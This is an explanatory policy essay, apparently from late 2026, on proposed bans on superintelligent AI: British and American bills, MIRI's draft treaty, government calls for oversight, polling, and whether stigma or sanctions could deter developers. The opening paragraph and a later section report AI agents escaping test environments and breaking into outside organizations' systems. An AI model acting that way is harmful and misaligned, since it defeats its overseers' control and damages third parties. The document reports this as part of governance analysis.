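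In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had also broken into other organizations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. None of these systems was superintelligent. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The incidents make it easier to believe that companies could lose control of a stronger system, but they are little evidence of how likely such a loss of control is to end in extinction.

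### Campaigns for a ban

The best-known demand for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organized by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Browne signed it, along with Hinton, Bengio and more than 800 other prominent people. Miotti points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

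The two conditions for lifting this ban distinguish it from the three weapons treaties, none of which specifies when its ban would end. The conditions probably attracted people who would not sign a permanent prohibition. But a treaty would have to specify who decides that scientists agree and how to measure public support, which the statement does not.

Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states that agree to prohibit it globally. He thinks every government should be able to accept this, because no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control. That is true if superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but a government that expects to control it, or fears that a rival will build it first, may see its interests differently.

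Browne's plan, like the landmine campaign, starts with willing countries. Most of the countries that might join do not host companies building the most capable AI, but Britain is an exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British ban could therefore require an important company to change its plans, as the landmine ban required France and Britain to give up mines.

Much of the campaigning comes from ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers in the House of Lords what plans they had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). Parliamentarians in Canada have also campaigned on the issue. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* reports that ControlAI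 also wrote the British bill to ban superintelligence and advised on the American one. The two bills are therefore less independent of each other than they look.

Miotti says that slowing AI development, as several company leaders suggested in September 2026, would not remove the danger of extinction. He also accepts that a national law can't stop another country from building superintelligence, so ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as the first step towards an international agreement.

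### The British and American bills

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a member without government backing make a short speech proposing a new law. Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, and to build "a coalition of the willing".

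Sobel also belongs to a larger ControlAI coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians. The coalition recognizes superintelligence as a security threat and supports binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which isn't the same as supporting a ban.

The UK government declined to back the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November. Such bills rarely become law without the government's help, and sponsors often introduce them mainly to draw attention to an issue.

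In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called it "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public. Its prospects are poor because Republicans control Congress and the bill contradicts White House AI policy.

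The terms below come from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft on which Sobel's bill is based, and from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar.

| | British draft | American summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence means** | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity |
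| **Limits on other AI work** | Monitors computing power, restricts dangerous skills and bans automated AI research | Pauses advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules |
| **Maximum penalty for a person** | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| **Maximum penalty for a company** | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines if the offence continues | The "corporate death penalty" |
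| **Action abroad** | Ministers must seek a worldwide ban | The United States pursues international agreements and uses export controls |

The two definitions would cover different systems. A specialized hacking program might be dangerous enough to meet the British test even if it could do nothing else. The American test includes AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks, and a court might decide that some existing models already do. Sanders's press release instead refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", so the final text could be narrower.

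ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier attempt to change British law, used yet another definition: AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A treaty would need one definition that every member accepted, which could take a long time to negotiate. Mines are much simpler than AI, and members of the Mine Ban Treaty still argued for years about anti-handling devices.

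Another problem with a test based on what a system can do is that a superintelligence might already be out of control by the time anyone confirmed that it met the definition. The British draft therefore also restricts what it calls precursors. Companies that supply computing power would have to record who uses it, how much and for what purpose. Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology on its own. It would be a crime to work towards AI that largely does AI research by itself, since this could speed up every later step.

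These rules would affect much more than superintelligence. An AI system that becomes better at programming will often become better at hacking as well, and the draft would require ministers to regulate skills that carry over in this way. Miotti says a separate draft, which he has shared with congressional offices, would allow AI development for defence and economic competitiveness to continue. The British draft would probably prevent some of that development, so companies would have good reason to oppose the bill even if they had no wish to build a superintelligence.

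The British offences apply only to work done in the United Kingdom, so a company could still do the same work in California. The draft therefore requires ministers to seek a worldwide agreement and to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months. The agreement should include inspections and enforcement, and let members take measures to "induce the accession of non-parties". One plan would have middle powers use economic sanctions to do this.

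### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, has written a full draft treaty. Its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The main rule is that no member may develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to. The rest of the draft is about how members could check each other's compliance.

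It does this mainly by limiting the computing used to train AI, measured in arithmetic operations. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the limit is about a twentieth of that. A company could keep using existing models but could not train another from scratch on GPT-4's scale.

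To enforce the limit, members would track AI chips. They would register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. A cluster of that size would need years to reach 10^24 operations, so anyone trying to break the limit sooner would need a larger one, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

The limit would become less useful as researchers learned to build more capable systems with less computing power. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban is harder to police, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large building or unusual electricity use.

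MIRI's draft agreement puts the United States and China at the head of the coalition, and of the council that would run the agreement, because they lead in AI development. If other countries signed and these two did not, the most dangerous work would continue. The two governments also distrust each other, so neither is likely to stop without evidence that the other has stopped. The draft relies on verification to provide that evidence.

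The missile agreements between Washington and Moscow followed this same reasoning, while the Mine Ban Treaty followed the opposite. MIRI thinks the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledges that they don't yet have the political will. Non-developer states would have a useful but secondary role, mainly tracking chips and preventing companies from moving to their territory.

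### Governments have asked for oversight

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a short statement about the most advanced AI models (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement makes three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

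The Call does not propose banning superintelligence, or even slowing AI development. It is not binding, and Hindustan Times (2026) points out that it neither specifies which capabilities would bring governments together nor creates the institution itself. Støre compared that institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests a body with inspectors that most countries join, including the major powers, rather than a treaty that starts without them.

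Matthias Spielkamp of the German group AlgorithmWatch criticized the Call for a different reason. He told cash.ch, in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He argued that the European Union and the United States could act sooner by enforcing existing EU rules and laws against hacking, and threatening executives with prison. Existing laws could punish a company for a hack, but they don't forbid it to build a superintelligence.

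Twenty-two leaders had signed by the end of the first day. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
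- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, which remained open to other leaders.

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, some by video, to discuss AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from eight other countries, including Britain and Japan, as well as the US treasury secretary. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Only six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed it, according to a Canadian government statement reported in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). All six except France had already signed the September statement.

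Ten companies also signed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral AI. They agreed to disclose what they know about the risks of their systems, let qualified outsiders test the systems and have a way to shut them down. The tests are to cover loss of control as well as deliberate misuse, and the results that aren't sensitive will go into a public database. Governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, and they planned confidential channels for whistleblowers.

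The Paris commitments are more specific than the September ones, and some of the companies that would have to carry them out have accepted them. But the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Burnham said at the meeting that he would make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency, as the 70 parliamentarians had asked, but he spoke of international standards rather than the prohibition they wanted. Japan's prime minister stressed that countries might choose different ways to monitor AI models.

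Neither the September call nor the Paris declaration proposes a treaty to prohibit superintelligence, whether among non-developer states or more widely. The demands for a ban have come from campaigners, researchers and legislators acting without their governments. In Canada, for example, the prime minister signed both the call and the declaration, while parliamentarians campaigned for more. The position on landmines was similar in the early 1990s, and this one could change as quickly. But no government seems to have invited others to negotiate a ban, as Canada did for landmines in October 1996.

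### How the signatories compare with the members of the weapons treaties

Thirteen of the 20 countries in the September call belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, and three others (Estonia, Finland and Latvia) recently left it. About half of the 20 belong to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and only Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa belong to the TPNW.

The gap exists because twelve of the 20 are umbrella states, none of which has joined the nuclear ban. These twelve signed a mild statement on AI that the United States had not signed, but a treaty that the United States actively opposed would be much harder for them to join, as the nuclear ban has been.

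Austria and Mexico, two of the most experienced sponsors of weapons bans, helped lead all three campaigns, but they were not among the first signatories of the September call, and no other Latin American country was either. Norway is the main link between those campaigns and the efforts on AI. In the campaigns, it helped gather states that wanted a prohibition. The countries it has gathered on AI have more money and technology than most supporters of the TPNW, but they have agreed only to better supervision.

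### What a prohibition treaty would have to say

A treaty that non-developer states could adopt on their own would need a definition of superintelligence, probably with computing limits like MIRI's so that inspectors had something to measure before a superintelligence existed. It would forbid members to develop, deploy or operate such a system, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do so. The ban on assistance would matter most, because most members would have no laboratory to close, and the treaty would have to specify whether the ban covered selling chips, hosting data centres or investing in an American AI company. Members would have to report large chip clusters and admit inspectors, and a technical body would need the power to lower the computing limits as methods improved. Other articles would set out how a developer state could join and prove that it had stopped dangerous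 work, and whether members could ever lift the ban, perhaps on the two conditions in the 2025 statement. The treaty would have to enter into force after a set number of ratifications, without requiring any from the United States or China. It would also need a rule on withdrawal, and the Mine Ban Treaty's six months might be far too short if a member could build a technology in that time that let it escape all its other obligations.

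## Could superintelligence be stigmatized?

A superintelligence treaty among non-developer states would place no legal duty on a company in California or Beijing. Unless its members could also apply economic pressure, they would have to rely on stigma, as supporters of the three weapons bans do. The treaty would have to make the technology seem abnormal, force governments to justify it, discourage companies and investors, and strengthen opponents inside the developer states. Some of this looks easier for superintelligence than it has been for nuclear weapons. But the treaty would also have to keep superintelligence from ever being built, and none of the three weapons bans had to prevent a weapon from coming into existence.

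### The builders would be in danger too

A government that lays mines expects them to hurt other people, whereas superintelligence could kill its builders along with everyone else if the scientists who fear it are right. Every state would then have a selfish reason to want a ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this argument in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that even North Korea, which defied international law to build nuclear weapons, has never used them on an enemy, because nobody would win a nuclear war.

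Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who expect cheating are imagining a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. They accept that some government might take that bet. But they think the real odds are far worse, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence. They think leaders who understood this would keep to a treaty and help enforce it.

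If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the odds, leaders who understand the odds don't need stigma to deter them, because fear for their own lives is enough. Stigma has to work on the leader or chief executive who believes in the 95 percent and expects an enormous reward. In the invented example of a state choosing when to use a weapon, stigma added 3 to the drawbacks and prevented only the least valuable uses. A superintelligence might be worth thousands on that scale to a developer that expected to control it. Rather than rely on condemnation to stop such people, Yudkowsky and Soares call for monitoring and, if a state presses ahead anyway, military force.

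Condemnation could still help by changing what leaders believe. A president who hears dozens of governments call a project suicidal may at least seek another assessment of the risk.

### Staff, customers and investors

Poland can order mines from a state-owned factory even if others disapprove. But the most capable AI comes from a handful of companies that depend on scarce researchers, outside funders and customers, all of whom can refuse to work with them.

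Some AI researchers are already alarmed. In July 2026 industry employees wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed and wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Hubinger shares the fear but says the risk from present models is low.

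Arms manufacturers rarely hear such warnings from their own engineers. Yet Hubinger works at Anthropic, and Jason Wolfe, who called the current pace "frankly terrifying", works at OpenAI. Someone who thinks the technology is coming anyway can conclude that it is better to be inside a company than outside. If only the most worried people leave, the remaining staff may be less cautious. In July 1945, about 70 Manhattan Project scientists petitioned the president not to use the atomic bomb before giving Japan a chance to surrender. The United States dropped two bombs the next month. Dissent would restrain a company more if whole teams refused a particular kind of work, or if the company could no longer fill their jobs.

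Almost one in four British adults told the pollster Opinium in September 2026 that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had only cut back, and people don't always describe their own habits accurately. A boycott of all AI also gives companies no reason to renounce superintelligence, because it hurts those that have renounced it as much as those racing to build it.

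Investors have more power over these companies, but the weapons cases are a poor guide to how they would use it. Textron could drop cluster munitions because it had plenty of other products. Investors in a company that mainly sells AI are paying in large part for the prospect of more capable models. A fund that wanted to finance useful AI but not superintelligence would also have trouble separating them, because the same research can lead to both.

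### What people tell pollsters

Public consent is the resource that campaigners seem closest to withdrawing. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, tested the Sanders and Casar bill. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offered people several alternatives to a ban. Public First's poll for Politico covered the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain.

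| Pollster or sponsor | Sample and date | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Future of Life Institute** | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
| **AI Policy Institute** | 1,007 US likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | 66% standards; 21% ban |
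| **AI Policy Institute** | Same survey | The same ban, or no regulation | 63% ban; 17% no regulation |
| **AI Policy Institute** | Same survey | Whether developers must first show that they can control smarter-than-human AI before they create it | 82% agree; 8% disagree |
| **Data for Progress** | More than 1,300 US likely voters, published 9 September 2026 | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support; 25% oppose |
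| **Public First** | More than 2,000 adults in each of six countries, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 45–51% pause; 31–40% continue |
| **Opinium** | UK adults, September 2026 | What should happen to the most powerful AI | 37% pause until there are stronger safeguards; 18% stop altogether |

In the AI Policy Institute's polling, support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The same ban gets 63 percent against no regulation and 21 percent against mandatory standards. The institute concludes that voters are rejecting unregulated AI more than they are calling for a ban. Support for a local ban on data centers also fell, from 57 to 38 percent, when the alternative included safety rules.

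But the ban in those questions covered everything more powerful than today's systems, which is much broader than a ban on superintelligence. The proposal that 82 percent agreed with is closer to what campaigners want, because it would forbid AI smarter than humans until companies could control it. That figure probably overstates support, since people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they have no other option.

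Far fewer people want a permanent ban. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the 64 percent in the 2025 survey combined 30 percent who said superintelligence should never be developed with 34 percent who said it should be developed only once it was shown to be safe. The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so its 68 percent doesn't show which of the two people supported. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, claimed more than his own data showed when he said in an institute announcement that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5 percent chose the fastest option, but the rest included people who were undecided or wanted regulated development.

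Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), dismisses the alarm as a product of inexperience, because a third of the people in the Politico poll had never or hardly ever used AI. Inexperience may explain some of the alarm, but the Future of Life Institute found that people who knew more about AI saw more of its benefits and also wanted tighter safeguards. The opposition also predates the warnings of 2026. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that 63 percent of 1,118 Americans surveyed in September 2023 wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

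Competition with China is a more serious obstacle. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 American adults YouGov surveyed on 16–18 September said the United States must develop AI faster than China. Many wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, the Politico poll found 44 percent for a pause and 40 percent against, and almost half said the country should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks. Among Canadians and Britons, whose countries have less of a lead to give up, 53 percent were willing to fall behind in exchange for safety.

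Other figures suggest that this obstacle is limited. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China.

Japan's government has ignored majority support for the TPNW for years, and American politicians may be able to do the same with support for a superintelligence ban. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided saying whether they supported a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, most Americans also expect somebody to build superhuman AI whether or not they want it, and voters who think a technology is inevitable may not punish a politician for allowing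 it. All of these surveys took place in democracies, so they don't measure opinion in China, the other main country developing AI.

### No victims and no clear line

People who had lost legs to mines could tell a conference what a mine does, and survivors of Hiroshima still testify about nuclear weapons in support of the TPNW. Superintelligence has no such witnesses because it doesn't exist yet, and if the worst predictions are right, it would leave no survivors to testify.

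The nearest substitutes are the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel responded by warning that safeguards were "unravelling". But the victims were companies, which suffered security breaches rather than physical injuries. The incidents have also made people worry mainly about similar incidents. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, in The Pulse of NH, describes a poll in which 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction.

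*Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) similarly finds that voters care most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. Campaigners could try to link superintelligence to those worries, as they linked mines to the rule against harming civilians, but the connection is weaker. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A ban on superintelligence would do little to protect his job, because self-driving trucks don't require superintelligence.

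Governments sometimes ban a weapon without waiting for victims. In 1995 the members of the CCW prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely. It helped campaigners that everyone can imagine going blind. The major powers also agreed to the ban, so it is better evidence that people can condemn a weapon in advance than that condemnation can stop a government that wants the weapon.

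Lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding, are a closer parallel. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, had Americans consider arguments for and against a treaty banning the development of these weapons. Majorities found the objections convincing, including the warning that enemies might gain the upper hand, but 74 percent still favoured the treaty and an international agency to enforce it. Broad support had not been enough to start negotiations on such a treaty by September 2026, when ministers were still calling for them to begin.

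Campaigners against superintelligence also have to condemn something that may look like a useful product. Anyone can recognize a mine, but a superintelligence would probably arrive as the next version of a system that people already use at work. Half of Americans say AI is good for them personally, even though 57 percent think it is bad for society. The summary by Sanders and Casar makes it harder to tell which systems are banned, because it includes those that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities. A company might therefore break the ban by selling a permitted product that a customer later improved.

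A practice might be easier to stigmatize than superintelligence itself. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. An employee could recognize a project with that aim and refuse to join it long before anyone could prove that the result was superintelligent. The boundary would still be uncertain, because a tool that helps programmers write ordinary software can also help them build better AI.

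### When Washington calls all AI "Super Intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He said the new term "sounds much better" and was more accurate, and that he hoped the rest of the world would adopt it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI ‘super intelligence’ as leaders jostle over dangers*. Khaama Press' *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

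Campaigners need "superintelligence" to mean one dangerous thing that does not exist yet. If Americans start using the word for chatbots and spam filters, a demand to ban superintelligence will sound like a demand to ban those too, which very few people want. Officials could also say that the country already has super intelligence and that it has killed no one. The new name also works against stigma because campaigners try to associate a weapon with things people already condemn, while Trump associated the word with national success when he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins."

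The American government's use of "super intelligence" as a name for AI probably does limited damage to the effort to stigmatize superintelligence. A treaty can define its own terms, and other governments don't have to follow American usage. Reports of the October polls still refer to "AI". The new name could backfire, since people who already think AI is developing too fast are unlikely to be reassured when their government calls it super intelligence. Campaigners could switch to a phrase such as "uncontrollable AI". They would lose some of the recognition gained since the 2025 statement, but the new phrase would describe the danger directly, and few governments would want to adopt it.

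Trump's policy is a bigger problem for them than his vocabulary. In the same speech he said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, and he compared warnings about extinction with warnings about climate change. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) notes that Trump promised to encourage the technology rather than restrict it. If stigma were working, a government outside the ban would probably make excuses, as Clinton did for his mines in Korea, but Trump boasted about his position.

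He has nevertheless made one concession to public concern. Later that month he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. He would have had little reason to do this if he felt no pressure, and 67 percent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in the Associated Press poll. But a government can also use a voluntary promise to avoid stricter rules while it carries on as before. Bower saw some states outside the Mine Ban Treaty try this.

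China has been more diplomatic. President Xi Jinping said in July that no single country should dominate AI and urged international cooperation, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. But a country that is behind in AI has good reason to say this whether or not it feels any stigma. China did not sign the September call for control of frontier AI either.

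### One developer is enough

A mine ban succeeds by reducing use. If stigma persuades four armies out of five to stop laying mines, fewer people step on them, even if the fifth continues. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, persuading four developers out of five achieves much less, because the fifth can still cause a catastrophe.

Suppose five developers could build a superintelligence, and stigma deters each of them with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. On average, four would hold back, which would be a major success for a mine ban. But the chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so there is about a 67 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. If stigma deters each developer with a probability of 0.95, the chance that all five hold back rises to about 77 percent. Reaching 90 percent would require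 a probability of about 0.98 for each developer.

By 2018 scientists widely agreed that nobody should yet use edited human embryos to start a pregnancy, and almost all of them held back. Then He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had done so and that twin girls had been born. Other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison, which probably discouraged imitators. If a developer broke a similar norm against building superintelligence and then lost control of it, there might be nobody in a position to condemn the developer.

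The example with five developers is simplified in several ways, including by treating them all as equally sensitive to stigma. If democracies are more exposed to pressure, as argued above, they probably are not. If stigma had a 0.95 probability of deterring each of four companies in open societies, but only a 0.3 probability of deterring a fifth in a country without a free press, the chance that none proceeded would be about 24 percent.

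It also assumes that the developers decide independently, but they read the same news and watch each other. A frightening accident could stop all of them at once, and if they always made the same choice, the chance that none proceeded would be the full 80 percent. One developer's restraint could also make another more likely to proceed. If four companies stopped, the fifth would have the market to itself and so more to gain by continuing, although it would also face the public's anger alone.

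Deterrence may only last for a while, because developers can reconsider. If five developers decide independently each year, and each has an 80 percent chance of being deterred, at least one would go ahead after about a year and a half on average. If that chance is 95 percent, the average rises to nearly four and a half years, and there is only a 28 percent chance that nobody has gone ahead after five years. The delay would still be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control superintelligence or governments used it to negotiate. An attempt might also fail, or produce a system that people could control.

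Yudkowsky and Soares think that eighty years without superintelligence might well be enough, and they cite the eighty years since the atomic bomb as proof that governments can manage a dangerous technology. But ten countries, counting South Africa, built nuclear weapons in that time, and by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, a single superintelligence would kill everyone.

### From condemnation to a binding agreement

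Supporters can reply that stigma doesn't have to stop every developer by itself if it could push the United States and China into a binding agreement with inspections, like the one MIRI has drafted. Stigma would then only have to get two governments to negotiate, and inspectors and courts would deal with the companies. If enforcement raised each developer's chance of holding back to 99 percent, the chance that all five held back would be about 95 percent.

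The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere is the most encouraging precedent. In the 1950s scientists found radioactive material from the tests in milk and in children's teeth, and the public alarm helped to push the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain into an agreement. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis also pushed them towards it, and because they could still test underground, the ban took away little that their armed forces wanted. A government that hoped to win the race to superintelligence would have to give up much more. France and China also stayed out of the test ban and kept exploding bombs in the atmosphere for years. The ban's members could tolerate that, but the members of a superintelligence treaty couldn't tolerate an outsider building one.

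The Sanders and Casar bill, which calls for international agreements as well as a domestic ban, shows how stigma might lead to a binding ban. Axios calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. If foreign governments had already adopted a treaty, American legislators could point to a finished text and to partners ready to sign. But the bill is unlikely to pass, and even a sympathetic president would need China to agree. In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the United States and China to begin a dialogue like the one Washington and Moscow held during the Cold War, and officials were already discussing a channel for raising concerns about AI. Talks about accidents would not amount to a prohibition, but they could give each side some practice in checking the other's claims.

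The test ban came 18 years after the first nuclear explosion, and fallout from hundreds of tests had caused much of the alarm that led to the ban. Campaigners against superintelligence would have to create enough alarm to reach an agreement before any superintelligence exists.

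## Could non-developer states impose costs rather than only condemn?

The three weapons bans gave their members little power to put material pressure on outsiders by withholding supplies, markets or finance. Russia makes its own mines, and no nuclear-armed state needs parts from the TPNW's members to keep its warheads. Some researchers think a superintelligence treaty could be different, because AI companies depend heavily on foreign suppliers. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but a Taiwanese company makes them using Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and mostly Korean memory.

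On this view, a treaty without the major powers matters if its members are willing to withhold something the developers need. Few middle powers could do much alone. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that a policy adviser at a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa said "nothing would happen" if Canadian prime minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, and thought Canada would need a coalition behind it first.

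### The middle-power agreement

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* preceded the most detailed plan for such a coalition, which came from the same researchers. They argue that middle powers can't win a race to superintelligence or stop one by themselves. The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies with a superpower and hopes it will respect the country's sovereignty after winning. The bet fails if the superpower loses control of its AI, and may also fail if the superpower stays in control and no longer needs allies. The researchers conclude that most middle powers should want to prevent everyone, including their friends, from building superintelligence.

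The middle powers' agreement would work alongside a system of computing limits and inspections, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty. The middle-power plan describes how other countries could pressure the United States and China into joining that system.

Members would first stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. A hospital in a member state might therefore lose access to an American model. The plan cites as a precedent the ban on chemical weapons, whose members may not sell certain chemicals to countries that haven't joined.

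The agreement would also list red lines in AI research and attach a penalty to each. If an outsider kept crossing them, members would act together, first tightening export controls, then imposing targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cutting off all economic ties. Outsiders would know the penalty for a breach in advance, and they would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

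None of this would start until the signatories had at least 20 percent of both the world's GDP and its population. Before then, a government could show that it was willing to take part, without provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions that were too weak to work.

The plan's researchers expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, because outsiders would lose more trade. One superpower might eventually join to isolate the other. If the United States joined, for example, China would face an economic bloc that included its main rival and most of its customers. The researchers think the remaining holdouts would probably follow, as long as this happened early enough.

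### Which countries could reach 20 percent?

World economic output was about $117 trillion in 2025, and the population was about 8.2 billion, according to estimates by the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations. The signatories would therefore need an annual output of about $23 trillion and about 1.65 billion people. The shares below are approximate and use market exchange rates.

| Possible coalition | Share of GDP | Share of population | Meets both tests |
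|---|---|---|---|
| The first 20 countries in the September 2026 call | 15% | 6% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same group plus Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa | 35% | 21% | Yes, narrowly |
| The EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |

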